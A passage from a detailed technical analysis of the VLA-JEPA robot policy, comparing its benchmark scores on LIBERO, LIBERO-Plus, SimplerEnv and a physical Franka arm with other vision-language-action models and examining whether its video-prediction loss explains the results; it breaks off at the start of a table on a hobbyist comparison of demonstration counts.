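| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 92.0 |
| LAPA | 65.7 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 55.4 |

VLA-JEPA had the highest average of all eleven, but only by a tiny margin. Its average works out to 1,944 successes in 2,000 trials, two more than OpenVLA-OFT and seven more than $\pi_{0.5}$. At these success rates, two equally good policies can easily differ by up to a percentage point by chance.

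The ranking can change when the same policies are tested again. *vla-eval* (2026) retested published checkpoints and measured 97.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 96.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, which would put VLA-JEPA second. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six open models all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, and the paper concludes that LIBERO provides "limited separation".

A good LIBERO score doesn't require a large model. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) mentions a policy called MINERVA that scores 95.1% with about half a million weights, roughly 1/4,000 as many as VLA-JEPA uses on a robot. MINERVA gets a task number instead of a written instruction, so it doesn't have to understand language. Still, its result suggests that LIBERO mostly measures whether a policy has learned 40 particular tasks from plenty of demonstrations.

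Sun and colleagues also note that VLA-JEPA beat the earlier methods that learn from human video or latent actions, and they take this as support for their criticism of those methods. VLA-JEPA beat LAPA by a large margin but UniVLA by only two points. These policies also differ in their backbones and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of either gap comes from how they learn latent actions.

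### LeRobot's check of its port

Hugging Face tested the converted LIBERO checkpoint with ten trials per task, 400 in total. Hugging Face's documentation lists these results:

| Suite | Successes in 100 trials | Listed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 93 | 95.0% |
| Object | 100 | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98 | 98.0% |
| Long | 96 | 93.0% |
| All four | 387 of 400 | 96.5% |

The success counts and rates for Spatial and Long don't match. The overall rate is listed as 96.5%, which is the average of the four listed rates, but 387 successes in 400 trials is 96.75%. Perhaps someone updated one column after a second run and forgot the other.

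The error hardly affects the conclusion. With 387 successes in 400 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 94.5% and 98.1%, a range that includes the paper's 97.2%. The port therefore seems to work about as well as the original, at least on LIBERO.

An independent test also supports the paper's figure. Sawada and Kasahara of Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Tokyo ran the released VLA-JEPA checkpoint through all 2,000 trials and measured 97.6%.

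LeRobot's test program can give two policies different starting arrangements on LIBERO, even with the same settings. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a bug report that the sequence of arrangements depends on when a policy finishes each trial. With only ten trials per task, the difference could shift a score slightly.

### LIBERO-Plus

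LIBERO-Plus tests how well a policy performs when the scene differs from its training data. *FlowVLA* (2026) describes 10,030 test episodes at five levels of difficulty, with seven kinds of change: the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise, and the layout of the objects. Each altered scene gets one trial, according to *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026).

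The benchmark also supplies altered scenes for training, but Sun and colleagues trained VLA-JEPA only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. They compared it with five other policies but not with $\pi_{0.5}$, which they included in their LIBERO and Franka tests. The last column below gives scores for $\pi_{0.5}$ from *JEPA-WAM* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026).

| What changes | VLA-JEPA (%) | Best of the five other policies (%) | $\pi_{0.5}$ (%) |
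|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 63.3 | 65.1 ($\pi_0$-FAST) | 69.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 67.1 | 46.2 (UniVLA) | 75.3 |
| Wording | 85.4 | 79.5 (OpenVLA-OFT) | 82.6 |
| Lighting | 95.6 | 88.7 (OpenVLA-OFT) | 96.7 |
| Background | 93.6 | 93.3 (OpenVLA-OFT) | 96.8 |
| Image noise | 66.3 | 79.0 ($\pi_0$) | 84.3 |
| Layout | 85.1 | 74.2 (OpenVLA-OFT) | 86.2 |
| Average | 79.5 | 69.6 (OpenVLA-OFT) | 84.5 |

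VLA-JEPA beat the five other policies on five of the seven changes, though by only 0.3 points on backgrounds. Its advantage was largest when the robot started from an unfamiliar position. It did worse than several of the other policies on noisy images.

The ten-point lead in the average is slightly too large because the two averages use different methods. VLA-JEPA's 79.5% is the plain mean of its seven category scores, but the plain mean for OpenVLA-OFT is 71.4%, not 69.6%. The lower figure gives more weight to categories with more tests, as *PLaW-VLA* (2026) explains for the same figure in its own table. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists 77.9% for VLA-JEPA over all tests together, though its scores for the individual categories are slightly different. VLA-JEPA leads by about eight points with either method, which is far too much to be chance in a benchmark of this size.

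Scores for the other policies can depend heavily on who ran the test. *ΔWAM* lists both the original result for $\pi_0$, 53.6%, and a rerun that scored 69.4%. With a changed camera viewpoint, the rerun succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 14% in the original. Sun and colleagues compare VLA-JEPA with the lower, original result. VLA-JEPA would still be ahead of the rerun, but by much less.

Leaving out $\pi_{0.5}$ matters more. It beats VLA-JEPA on every kind of change except wording, and its score is consistent across papers. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured 84.45% for the official checkpoint, and *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured 84.3% with the released version of the benchmark, which adds stray text to most instructions. VLA-JEPA was therefore the best policy in its own comparison, but $\pi_{0.5}$ was better.

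After the nut video, a reader asked what would happen if the nut or camera moved or the lighting changed. In simulation, VLA-JEPA handles new lighting well and moved objects fairly well, but it fails more than a third of the time when the camera's viewpoint changes. It had trained on 50 demonstrations per task with the objects in varied positions, far more variety than in the nut recordings.

### SimplerEnv

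SimplerEnv simulates two physical robots, Google's robot and a small arm called WidowX. It provides no demonstrations of its own, so policies train on recordings from the physical robots and then have to work in the simulator, where everything looks a little different. Sun and colleagues trained VLA-JEPA on one public collection of recordings for each robot.

On the Google robot, VLA-JEPA averaged 65.2% over four kinds of task. It was much better at picking things up (88.3%) than at placing them (49.1%). RoboVLMs, the best other policy with a full set of results, averaged 51.7%. A version of VLA-JEPA whose pretraining left out human videos did better than both, at 78.4%.

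The WidowX tasks are putting a spoon on a towel, putting a carrot on a plate, stacking cubes and putting an eggplant in a basket. *Reflective VLA* (2026) and *vla-eval* both use 24 trials for each. Sun and colleagues' percentages fit that number, so it's possible to work out the likely counts:

| WidowX task | VLA-JEPA | LAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 18 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Carrot on plate | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
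| Stacking cubes | 3 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Eggplant in basket | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Total | 55 of 96 (57.3%) | 55 of 96 (57.3%) |

The two policies tie for the highest average in the paper's table. The paper's text ranks villa-X first and VLA-JEPA second, but the table gives villa-X an average of only 40.8%. The text may date from a draft with different numbers. The table is more useful here because it includes the individual task scores, and villa-X's average agrees with them.

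Two other averages in the same table don't match their task scores. The table lists an average of 48.3% for $\pi_0$-FAST, but its four task scores average 32.1%. It lists 40.1% for $\pi_0$, whose scores average 27.1%. VLA-JEPA scores higher than both policies whichever averages are used.

VLA-JEPA tied with LAPA even though LAPA had the advantage of training on 100 successful runs from inside the simulator. But VLA-JEPA stacked the cubes in only three of 24 attempts, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use it for precise work. Of the four WidowX tasks, stacking depends most on lining up two objects accurately, which screwing on a nut also requires.

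Other policies have done far better on WidowX. X-VLA, a 2025 model that Sun and colleagues didn't include, succeeded in 94.8% of trials when *vla-eval* retested it. VLA-JEPA was tested in only 96 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, still far below X-VLA's.

### The Franka experiment

For their physical test, Sun and colleagues fitted the Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and used three cameras, one on the wrist. In the demonstrations, the arm moved grapes, apples, mangoes and oranges from a table to a plate or bowl. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained VLA-JEPA for 20,000 steps.

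The paper's physical robot tests used 100 demonstrations across three tasks, an average of about 33 per task, rather than 13. The arm was the same make as the one in the pretraining data. Training also used 256 examples per step, while y4mn4t's hobbyist cube policy trained for the same number of steps with only eight examples in each.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same demonstrations and tested all three policies in three settings, with ten trials per task:

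| Setting | What the robot had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | the tasks in the demonstrations | VLA-JEPA first |
| Shuffled layouts | the same tasks with the objects rearranged at random | VLA-JEPA first |
| New tasks | a banana into a bowl, a peach onto a plate, grapes onto the top of a shelf | VLA-JEPA second |

Among the new tasks, VLA-JEPA and $\pi_{0.5}$ each succeeded about half the time with the banana. The peach was difficult because of its irregular shape, and the robot often crossed the safety limits the researchers had set for its movements. No policy got the grapes onto the shelf, which hadn't appeared in the demonstrations. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ drove the arm straight into the shelf. VLA-JEPA also failed, but it approached from behind and raised the gripper higher, which Sun and colleagues count as a sign of better generalization.

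The policies also failed in different ways. $\pi_{0.5}$ was better at reaching for the object named in the instruction but often broke the safety limits on the way. VLA-JEPA rarely broke them but was more likely to grasp the wrong object, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a lack of detailed reasoning about the instruction. This weakness would matter much less for a robot that does only one task, like the one in the nut video.

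The difference in safety may come partly from the type of command used rather than the models themselves. VLA-JEPA's commands move the gripper directly, while $\pi_0$ and probably $\pi_{0.5}$ output changes in joint angles. A small error in a joint near the base of the arm can move the gripper a long way, so joint commands could make it easier to cross a limit.

VLA-JEPA could also recover from a failed grasp by reopening the gripper and trying again, while the other two policies kept it closed and carried on. The Franka demonstrations contained no retries, so Sun and colleagues think VLA-JEPA learned to retry from human videos, where people often need a second attempt. Retrying is useful on a cheap arm, which will miss fairly often.

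These results come from very few trials. A policy that succeeds in five of ten trials could have a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. Even with the 30 trials in each setting, two policies' success rates would have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that VLA-JEPA can compete with $\pi_{0.5}$ on simple tasks with a familiar arm, but the exact ranking is uncertain.

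### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Newer models have passed VLA-JEPA on LIBERO by a small margin. *ThinkWAM* (November 2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 trials, or 98.7%. That is 30 more successes than VLA-JEPA had, a real difference, but one that few users would notice. *NF-VLA* (November 2026) reports 98.35%.

Success on LIBERO says little about how well a policy handles altered scenes. NF-VLA beats VLA-JEPA on LIBERO but scores only 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The highest score there comes from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), published in June, the same month that LeRobot added VLA-JEPA:

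| Policy | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 91.4 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 89 |
| ΔWAM | 87.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with an added JEPA objective | 86.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 84.3 to 85.7 |
| La-JEPA, largest version tested | 84.1 |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 82.5 |
| VLA-JEPA | 77.9 or 79.5 |
| PLaW-VLA | 72.7 |
| NF-VLA | 72.6 |

These figures come from different papers whose methods of testing and averaging differ slightly, so gaps of a point or two mean little. But VLA-JEPA is now well behind the leaders. In tests where the robot starts from an unfamiliar position, the "Context" version of Qwen-RobotManip succeeds 83.9% of the time, compared with 67.1% for VLA-JEPA. The Qwen model uses a record of the trial so far, which helps it adapt, while VLA-JEPA uses only the latest images and arm position.

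Model size doesn't explain the gap. The smallest La-JEPA scores 80.0% with about 0.74 billion weights, a third of what VLA-JEPA needs to run on a robot, and without pretraining on robot data.

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes one thing at a time and keeps it fixed during a trial. Two newer benchmarks are harder. In one, Sawada and Kasahara applied six kinds of change separately and then all together, from the same starting arrangements. Even when the changes were mild, 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures in the combined test were in arrangements where it had succeeded with each change alone. On a real table, the light, the camera and the objects may all shift a little from one day to the next, so testing each change separately can make a policy look more reliable than it is.

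In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead changed the scene while the robot was moving. They ran each of 8,000 test cases twice with identical opening actions, once with a sudden change and once without. VLA-JEPA succeeded in 73.5% of cases without the change and 54.3% with it, which put it sixth of fourteen policies. $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. Moving the target or its destination lowered VLA-JEPA's success rate by 33.7 points, and moving the camera or adding image noise lowered it by 30.3, while changes in lighting, colours and clutter lowered it by only 7.3.

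The fourteen policies include all four from ROBOTIS's physical test, in which GR00T N1.7 did best. In simulation with mid-task changes, GR00T succeeded in 50.0% of cases, behind VLA-JEPA and MolmoAct2 (66.9%) but ahead of FastWAM (24.0%). The two tests used different tasks and training data, but the difference in rankings is a reason not to choose a policy for a real arm by its simulated score alone.

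## Does the prediction loss explain the results?

VLA-JEPA differs from a diffusion policy in several ways, and any of them could explain its scores. It pretrains on 220,000 video clips of people, it learns to predict the latents of future video frames, and, like most VLAs, it learns from tens of thousands of robot demonstrations before fine-tuning. If the robot demonstrations account for most of its performance, the world model adds little for the compute it takes, and another pretrained VLA would do just as well.

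These causes are hard to separate because the human clips have no action labels and can train the model only through the prediction loss. Switching off the loss would therefore also remove the clips' influence. A clean test of the loss would compare two policies trained on the same robot demonstrations and no human clips, one with the loss and one without. Sun and colleagues don't report this comparison. They did train a version without the human clips, but their method still trained it to predict video from the robot demonstrations.

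### What the human clips add

| Success rate (%) | With human clips | Without human clips |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 65.2 | 78.4 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Adding the clips produced 23 more successes in 2,000 trials on LIBERO, which is barely more than chance would produce. It raised the score on LIBERO-Plus by almost 17 points. On the Google robot, the version with clips did much worse than the version without them, mostly because it placed objects successfully in 49.1% of trials, compared with 86.1% without clips.

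Sun and colleagues conclude that human video makes existing skills more robust but doesn't teach new ones. They think good robot demonstrations matter more than human video for familiar tasks and for moving from physical recordings to a simulator. In a further test on LIBERO-Plus, robustness kept improving as they raised the share of human clips in pretraining.

The clips may simply have given the backbone more varied images, which could help whether or not the model predicts anything. Without the clips, success fell by 28 points on noisy images and by 23 points each on new backgrounds and new camera viewpoints, but by only 10 to 13 points when the objects, the arm's starting position or the wording changed. Training on the same clips with another task, such as writing captions, would test this explanation, but Sun and colleagues didn't try it.

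Varied images can have an effect of this size. Clémente and colleagues randomly alter the images used to train La-JEPA, their small policy built on V-JEPA 2.1. Without these alterations, its score on LIBERO-Plus fell by 13 points.

The result on the Google robot may also simply reflect how much each version trained on robot data. The paper doesn't specify whether the two pretraining runs were equally long, but if both lasted 50,000 steps, the version without clips spent all of them on robot data. Each robot demonstration would then have supplied about 168 training examples, compared with about 43 in the version with clips if its examples were spread evenly over all clips and demonstrations.

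### How far ahead to predict

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of future steps that the model predicts:

| LIBERO success rate (%) | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.0 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| Object | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Goal | 95.8 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| Long | 89.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 |
| Average | 94.8 | 96.1 | 95.5 |

The VLA-JEPA paper suggests that a prediction horizon of four steps provides too little information, especially for long tasks, and that sixteen steps provide too much redundant information. On long tasks, the gap between four and eight steps is 25 successes in 500 trials, more than chance variation in testing would normally produce. This hints that the prediction task influences the robot's movements, since otherwise the horizon shouldn't matter.

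It is only a hint, because the table has no column for zero steps. The number of latent action tokens per step also changed with the horizon, from six tokens at four steps to three tokens at eight steps. At sixteen steps, the paper's formula gives one and a half tokens, which is impossible, so that run must have set the number some other way.

The column for eight steps also has the same scores for Spatial, Goal and Long as the version without human clips, and Object differs by only 0.2 points, so both sets of scores probably come from the same policy. If they do, the 17-point drop on LIBERO-Plus may include the loss of robot pretraining as well as of the human clips, because the paper describes the policies in the horizon test as "directly fine-tuned on the LIBERO dataset", which could mean that they had no pretraining. However, the paper's description of the version without clips suggests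 that this version was pretrained on robot data, so the horizon test may instead have started from that checkpoint, and the published details don't show which explanation is correct.

### Later models with and without the loss

In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that is missing for VLA-JEPA. Their policy has 0.9 billion weights, and its only visual input is the latents of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. A predictor estimates the latents of future frames, and a flow-matching action head uses the predictor's intermediate results. Both networks start from random weights and train on 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations.

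The test set the weight of the prediction loss to zero and kept everything else the same, including the random seed, the number of training steps and the placeholder tokens for future frames. With the loss, success rose from 91.65% to 97.25% on LIBERO and from 68.81% to 79.25% on LIBERO-Plus. A third version without the placeholders scored 92.55% and 65.86%, so the extra tokens explain little of the gain. Each figure comes from one training run, but the ten-point difference on LIBERO-Plus, measured over 10,030 test scenes, is hard to attribute to chance.

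Another of their experiments separates prediction from ordinary robot pretraining. They first trained only the predictor on DROID's videos and instructions. It also received the arm's current position, but no action labels. Then they trained the whole policy on the target task as before:

| Success rate (%) | Predictor from random weights | Predictor pretrained on DROID |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.25 | 98.70 |
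| LIBERO-Plus | 79.25 | 91.50 |
| RoboCasa-GR1 (simulated humanoid) | 50.92 | 55.58 |
| Clearing a table (two physical arms) | 55 | 75 |
| Racking a saucer (two physical arms) | 35 | 85 |

Almost three times as much training on LIBERO raised the unpretrained version's LIBERO-Plus score only to 81.64%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. On the physical robot, successes in 40 trials rose from 18 to 32. This is the best evidence so far that learning to predict video can help a robot even when the videos don't include motor commands.

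A VLA with ordinary pretraining still did better on that robot. PRTS, which has 5 billion weights and was pretrained on robot actions, succeeded in 39 of the 40 trials. Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on different schedules, so this comparison is rougher than the one between their own two versions.

PLaW-VLA shows smaller gains from the loss. It adds a predictor of V-JEPA 2 latents to $\pi_{0.5}$, and its action head uses the predicted latents as input. Training has three stages: prediction on human and robot video without actions, then prediction and action together on large robot datasets, and finally fine-tuning on the target task. *PLaW-VLA* reports what happens when each part is missing:

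| Version | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.40 | 72.70 |
| No prediction loss in fine-tuning | 96.30 | 67.56 |
| No video stage | 96.28 | 69.05 |
| No video stage and no world model | 96.05 | 65.49 |
| No robot stage | 95.65 | 66.03 |
| No video stage and no robot stage | 94.05 | 60.80 |

All three candidates contribute here, robot pretraining slightly more than the others. But the robot stage includes the prediction loss, and both early stages include simulated data from another part of LIBERO, so these stages are unusually relevant to the test.

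Part of the benefit was just faster learning. The figures above come from 30,000 steps of fine-tuning. After 50,000 steps, the version that skipped both early stages had come within three points of the complete version on LIBERO-Plus.

PLaW-VLA starts from the weights of $\pi_{0.5}$, which scores about 84% on LIBERO-Plus when fine-tuned in the normal way. The complete PLaW-VLA scores 12 points lower. So although the prediction loss helps within this design, the design as a whole made $\pi_{0.5}$ less robust to altered scenes.

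Like VLA-JEPA, La-JEPA doesn't predict the future while the robot is running. Clémente and colleagues compared La-JEPA's smallest version with one trained on actions alone. Joint training raised success from 95.7% to 97.9% on LIBERO and from 75.0% to 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks, it added 4.8 points in clean scenes and 2.9 in cluttered ones.

They also repeated the comparison with three random seeds, using an earlier version of the training recipe. The gains on LIBERO-Plus were 1.4, 1.7 and 3.3 points. The effect is therefore more certain than in the other papers, but it is also smaller.

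### The stray text in LIBERO-Plus

Clémente and colleagues also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus that affects how to interpret all these scores. The released test program adds the settings of the altered scene to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 tests. An instruction to put the soup in the basket, for example, ends with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". A test of a new camera angle therefore also tests whether the policy can ignore irrelevant text in the instruction.

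When the available policies were retested with corrected instructions, FastWAM's score rose from 51.5% to 70.8%, and the versions of La-JEPA gained about 4 to 6 points. Policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4 points, probably because their language training makes them less sensitive to odd text. VLA-JEPA is also built on a vision-language model, so its score is probably about right.

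The fault could still distort the tests of the prediction loss. La-JEPA's comparison used the uncorrected instructions. Zhang and colleagues list FastWAM at 51.5%, so they probably used the uncorrected instructions too. Some of the measured benefit may come from the policy learning to ignore text it should never have received. In V-JEPA Policy, pretraining the predictor raised the success rate with altered wording from 64.9% to 94.6%, by far its largest gain. A small policy trained only on LIBERO's few instructions can learn a lot from DROID's, but VLA-JEPA's backbone has much less to gain from them.

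### Adding prediction to an existing VLA

*Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) describes the design closest to VLA-JEPA's. During fine-tuning, $\pi_{0.5}$ has an additional network that predicts future video from the vision-language backbone's features. The prediction error adjusts the backbone but not the action head. The developers delete the additional network after training, so the policy on the robot has the same structure as an ordinary $\pi_{0.5}$.

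The paper tests this on a physical two-armed ALOHA robot with four tasks: stacking three bowls, hanging a cup on a stand, putting a wooden block on a towel, and putting a drink in a basket and lifting it. Both policies trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task with the same training budget, and each had 20 trials per task. Success rose from 34 of 80 trials (42.5%) to 49 of 80 (61.25%).

If the policies were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The data are consistent with a benefit of anywhere from about 3 to 34 points. More than half of the 15 additional successes came from stacking bowls, and only one came from the cup task.

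In simulation, the additional network raised success on LIBERO-Plus by only half a percentage point, from 84.66% to 85.15%. On RoboTwin the gain was 13 points, but the success rate for ordinary $\pi_{0.5}$ came from an earlier publication, so the two policies may not have been trained under the same conditions.

The paper also reports that starting the additional network from the weights of a trained video generator lowered the best version's RoboTwin score from 71.2% to 68.0%. The network's errors seem to be useful to the backbone even without video pretraining. VLA-JEPA's predictor also starts from random weights.

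### What carries over to VLA-JEPA

| Model | LIBERO without and with the loss (%) | LIBERO-Plus without and with the loss (%) | Network that learns to predict, at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA Policy | 91.65, 97.25 | 68.81, 79.25 | runs and predicts |
| PLaW-VLA | 96.30, 97.40 | 67.56, 72.70 | runs and predicts |
| La-JEPA, smallest version | 95.7, 97.9 | 75.0, 79.5 | runs without predicting |
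| $\pi_{0.5}$ with added video network | 96.85, 98.05 | 84.66, 85.15 | deleted |

Every model did better with the prediction loss, so VLA-JEPA's probably helps too, but it is unclear how much. The largest gain, V-JEPA Policy's, is probably the least relevant. That model learns control from random weights, and without the prediction loss it has only the recorded actions to learn from, whereas VLA-JEPA's backbone has already learned about objects and language from other data.

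In V-JEPA Policy and PLaW-VLA, the action head also depends directly on the predictor. Removing the prediction loss leaves a predictor in the policy that has never learned to predict, which may itself do some harm. If VLA-JEPA's loss were removed, the only comparable leftover in the action head's path would be the 24 latent action tokens.

La-JEPA and the modified $\pi_{0.5}$ are better guides. Their results suggest that the prediction loss on robot data might add between half a point and five points on altered scenes, and perhaps more on a physical robot. This estimate is extrapolated from models with different backbones, and the modified $\pi_{0.5}$ also predicted a video generator's latents instead of V-JEPA's.

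A difference of a few points wouldn't explain VLA-JEPA's lead on LIBERO-Plus. The version without human clips still had the prediction loss, and it averaged 62.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, which learns from recorded actions, averages 71.4% calculated the same way. So VLA-JEPA needed the clips to get ahead. The prediction loss was essential because the clips could train the model only through it, but it was not enough with robot data alone.

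Ordinary robot pretraining can also have a large effect. Clémente and colleagues report that Qwen-RobotManip scores 89% on LIBERO-Plus with this pretraining and 78.3% without it. There is no comparable figure for VLA-JEPA, because Sun and colleagues don't report a version that clearly lacks DROID but keeps the human clips. The two policies that Sam and Tsetserukou trained from scratch failed every trial, which suggests that pretraining is necessary on a hobbyist's budget but doesn't show which part of it matters.

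For someone fine-tuning VLA-JEPA in LeRobot, the more useful results come from experiments that changed only fine-tuning. PLaW-VLA scored five points lower on LIBERO-Plus when fine-tuned without the prediction loss, and $\pi_{0.5}$ gained 15 successes when fine-tuned with one. These results strengthen the case for leaving the world model on when the backbone is trainable.

### What is lost by discarding the predictor?

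Deleting VLA-JEPA's predictor doesn't hurt the current model's performance, because the action head never receives the predictions. A different design might make better use of the predictor.

PLaW-VLA provides the most direct comparison between the effect of the prediction loss and the effect of letting the action head use the predicted latents. Training with the loss but without that access lowered success by 0.55 points on LIBERO and 2.89 on LIBERO-Plus. Removing the loss but keeping the access lowered success by about twice as much on each benchmark, so the loss contributed more to that model's performance than access to the predictions did.

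*PLaW-VLA* also reports a larger drop in success on LIBERO, from 97.4% to 93.05%, when the predictions were hidden from the finished policy without retraining it. This shows that the policy relied on the predictions, but not that it needed them, since a version retrained without them did almost as well. Success fell in the Spatial, Object and Long suites but not in Goal.

FastWAM's developers make the general case for skipping prediction at run time. Zhang and colleagues summarise their result as showing that learning to predict the future improves a policy's internal representations even if the policy never predicts the future on the robot. Skipping prediction also saves time. On one consumer graphics card, Clémente and colleagues timed a call to LingBot-VA, which generates future video as it runs, at about 4.8 seconds, compared with 88 milliseconds for FastWAM and 25 milliseconds for La-JEPA.

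However, FastWAM skips the prediction but keeps the large video network trained to make it. That network still processes the current images on the robot, so the policy can use whatever it has learned about how scenes change. La-JEPA works the same way. VLA-JEPA deletes its predictor entirely, so the prediction loss can help the policy only through what the backbone learned from it during training. FastWAM's result therefore supports skipping the prediction on the robot, but the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ is better evidence for deleting the predictor.

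The difference could matter because V-JEPA Policy's 12-point gain from DROID came from pretraining a predictor that the robot kept using. If VLA-JEPA's 12-layer predictor learned similar things during pretraining, the user loses some of what it learned by removing the predictor.

The speed argument is also weaker for predicting latents than for predicting video. V-JEPA Policy runs its predictor once per call and takes 178 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, while FastWAM takes 203 and uses about three times as much memory. PLaW-VLA's predictor adds roughly 70 milliseconds on a much faster data-centre card. That delay is acceptable with long action chunks, but VLA-JEPA's chunks last only 0.23 seconds on a typical hobby arm.

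### Using a world model to choose between movements

A predictor could also check a movement before the robot makes it. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on simulated tasks. A fine-tuned $\pi_0$ proposed eight movements from the same image. A separate world model used the motor commands for each movement to predict the resulting V-JEPA 2.1 latents. The robot took the first step of the movement whose predicted outcome was closest to a target image, and then the process repeated.

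Selecting among eight proposals with the world model raised success from 65% to 77% on sixteen tasks, and from 25% to 49% on variants with objects related to those in training. Selecting with an untrained predictor gave worse results than no selection, so the benefit came from what the world model had learned. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without selection, because none of the eight proposals was good.

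However, Alrasheed and colleagues took the target images from an expert's run of the same episode, so the world model always had a picture of what the scene should look like a few steps later. Without these images, it plans poorly. When it searched for movements on its own and predicted five steps ahead, it succeeded in 30% of episodes with only a picture of the finished task and in 76% with expert images of the scene five steps later.

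Better prediction wouldn't solve this. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. This happens because good movements don't always bring the scene closer to the goal. A gripper may have to move away from the nut to approach it from above, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead scores this as moving away from the goal.

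For a task like the one in the nut video, the target images might be easier to get. The nut started in nearly the same place every time, so images from one of the 13 demonstrations might work. But if the nut or the camera moved, those images would show the wrong scene.

VLA-JEPA's predictor can't choose between candidate movements, because its input is the latent action tokens, which the backbone produces before the action head draws its random noise. Eight draws of noise would give eight different movements but only one set of tokens, and so only one predicted future. Choosing between movements requires a predictor that takes motor commands as input, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Such a predictor can't learn from human clips unless the actions are inferred first, and VLA-JEPA's largest measured gain came from those clips.

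## Is 13 demonstrations against 100 a fair comparison?

No, because the two figures differ in nearly everything that affects how many demonstrations a robot needs. One comes from LeRobot's nut video and the other from Asuka Zheng's memory of an earlier project:

| | VLA-JEPA | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the task | 13 | 100 |
| Robot demonstrations in pretraining | 76,000 | none, if it was the usual kind |
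| Video clips of people in pretraining | 220,000 | none, if it was the usual kind |
| Weights | about 2.3 billion on the robot | 263 million in LeRobot's version |
| Task | picking up a nut and screwing it on | a similar one |
| Starting positions | mostly the same | unknown |
| Date | June 2026 | early 2025 |
| Success rate | not published | not given |

Neither number is known to be a minimum, either. Let $N(p)$ be the smallest number of demonstrations with which a kind of policy reaches the success rate $p$. A claim about how much data VLA-JEPA saves is a claim about the ratio

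$$R(p) = \frac{N_{\text{diffusion}}(p)}{N_{\text{VLA-JEPA}}(p)}$$

The video shows that 13 demonstrations were enough for some unknown success rate, and Zheng's comment suggests that 100 were enough for another. Both are upper limits on $N$, so dividing one by the other gives no limit on the ratio of the true values. That ratio would be 2.3 if the diffusion policy needed only 30 demonstrations and VLA-JEPA needed all 13, but 20 if the diffusion policy needed all 100 and VLA-JEPA needed only 5.

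Someone who downloads the checkpoint doesn't have to collect the 76,000 robot demonstrations, so for that person 13 is the number that matters. But the 76,000 do count in a claim that the method learns more from each demonstration, because Sun and colleagues pretrained the model on them. Many other VLAs have similar pretraining, so even a fair win over a diffusion policy might show only the benefit of pretraining, rather than any advantage specific to VLA-JEPA.

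The fixed position of the nut could matter just as much, because it made the task easier. It was also a sensible way to use so few recordings. *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation* (2026) notes that the standard advice is to vary the conditions as much as possible, but that fine-tuning can become brittle when there are only a few demonstrations for each condition. With 13 recordings, LeRobot's team could teach one position fairly thoroughly or spread them thinly over many. If Zheng's 100 demonstrations covered a whole table, the diffusion policy learned a harder version of the task.

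### The closest controlled test

Cowling trained several kinds of policy on the same demonstrations of one task, using training sets of different sizes, including 12 and 100 demonstrations. An SO-101 arm had to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, with two red balls on the table as distractions. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations with the balls in pseudorandom positions, set 25 aside, and drew the training sets from the rest so that each set included all the smaller ones.

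The study covers ACT, the diffusion policy and two VLAs, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. For each number of demonstrations, Cowling trained several copies and tested them on the same ten arrangements of the balls. Including side experiments, this took 1,340 trials over 17 days in September and October 2026. These are the successes for the versions that worked:

| Demonstrations | $\pi_{0.5}$ | ACT | SmolVLA | Diffusion policy |
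|---|---|---|---|---|
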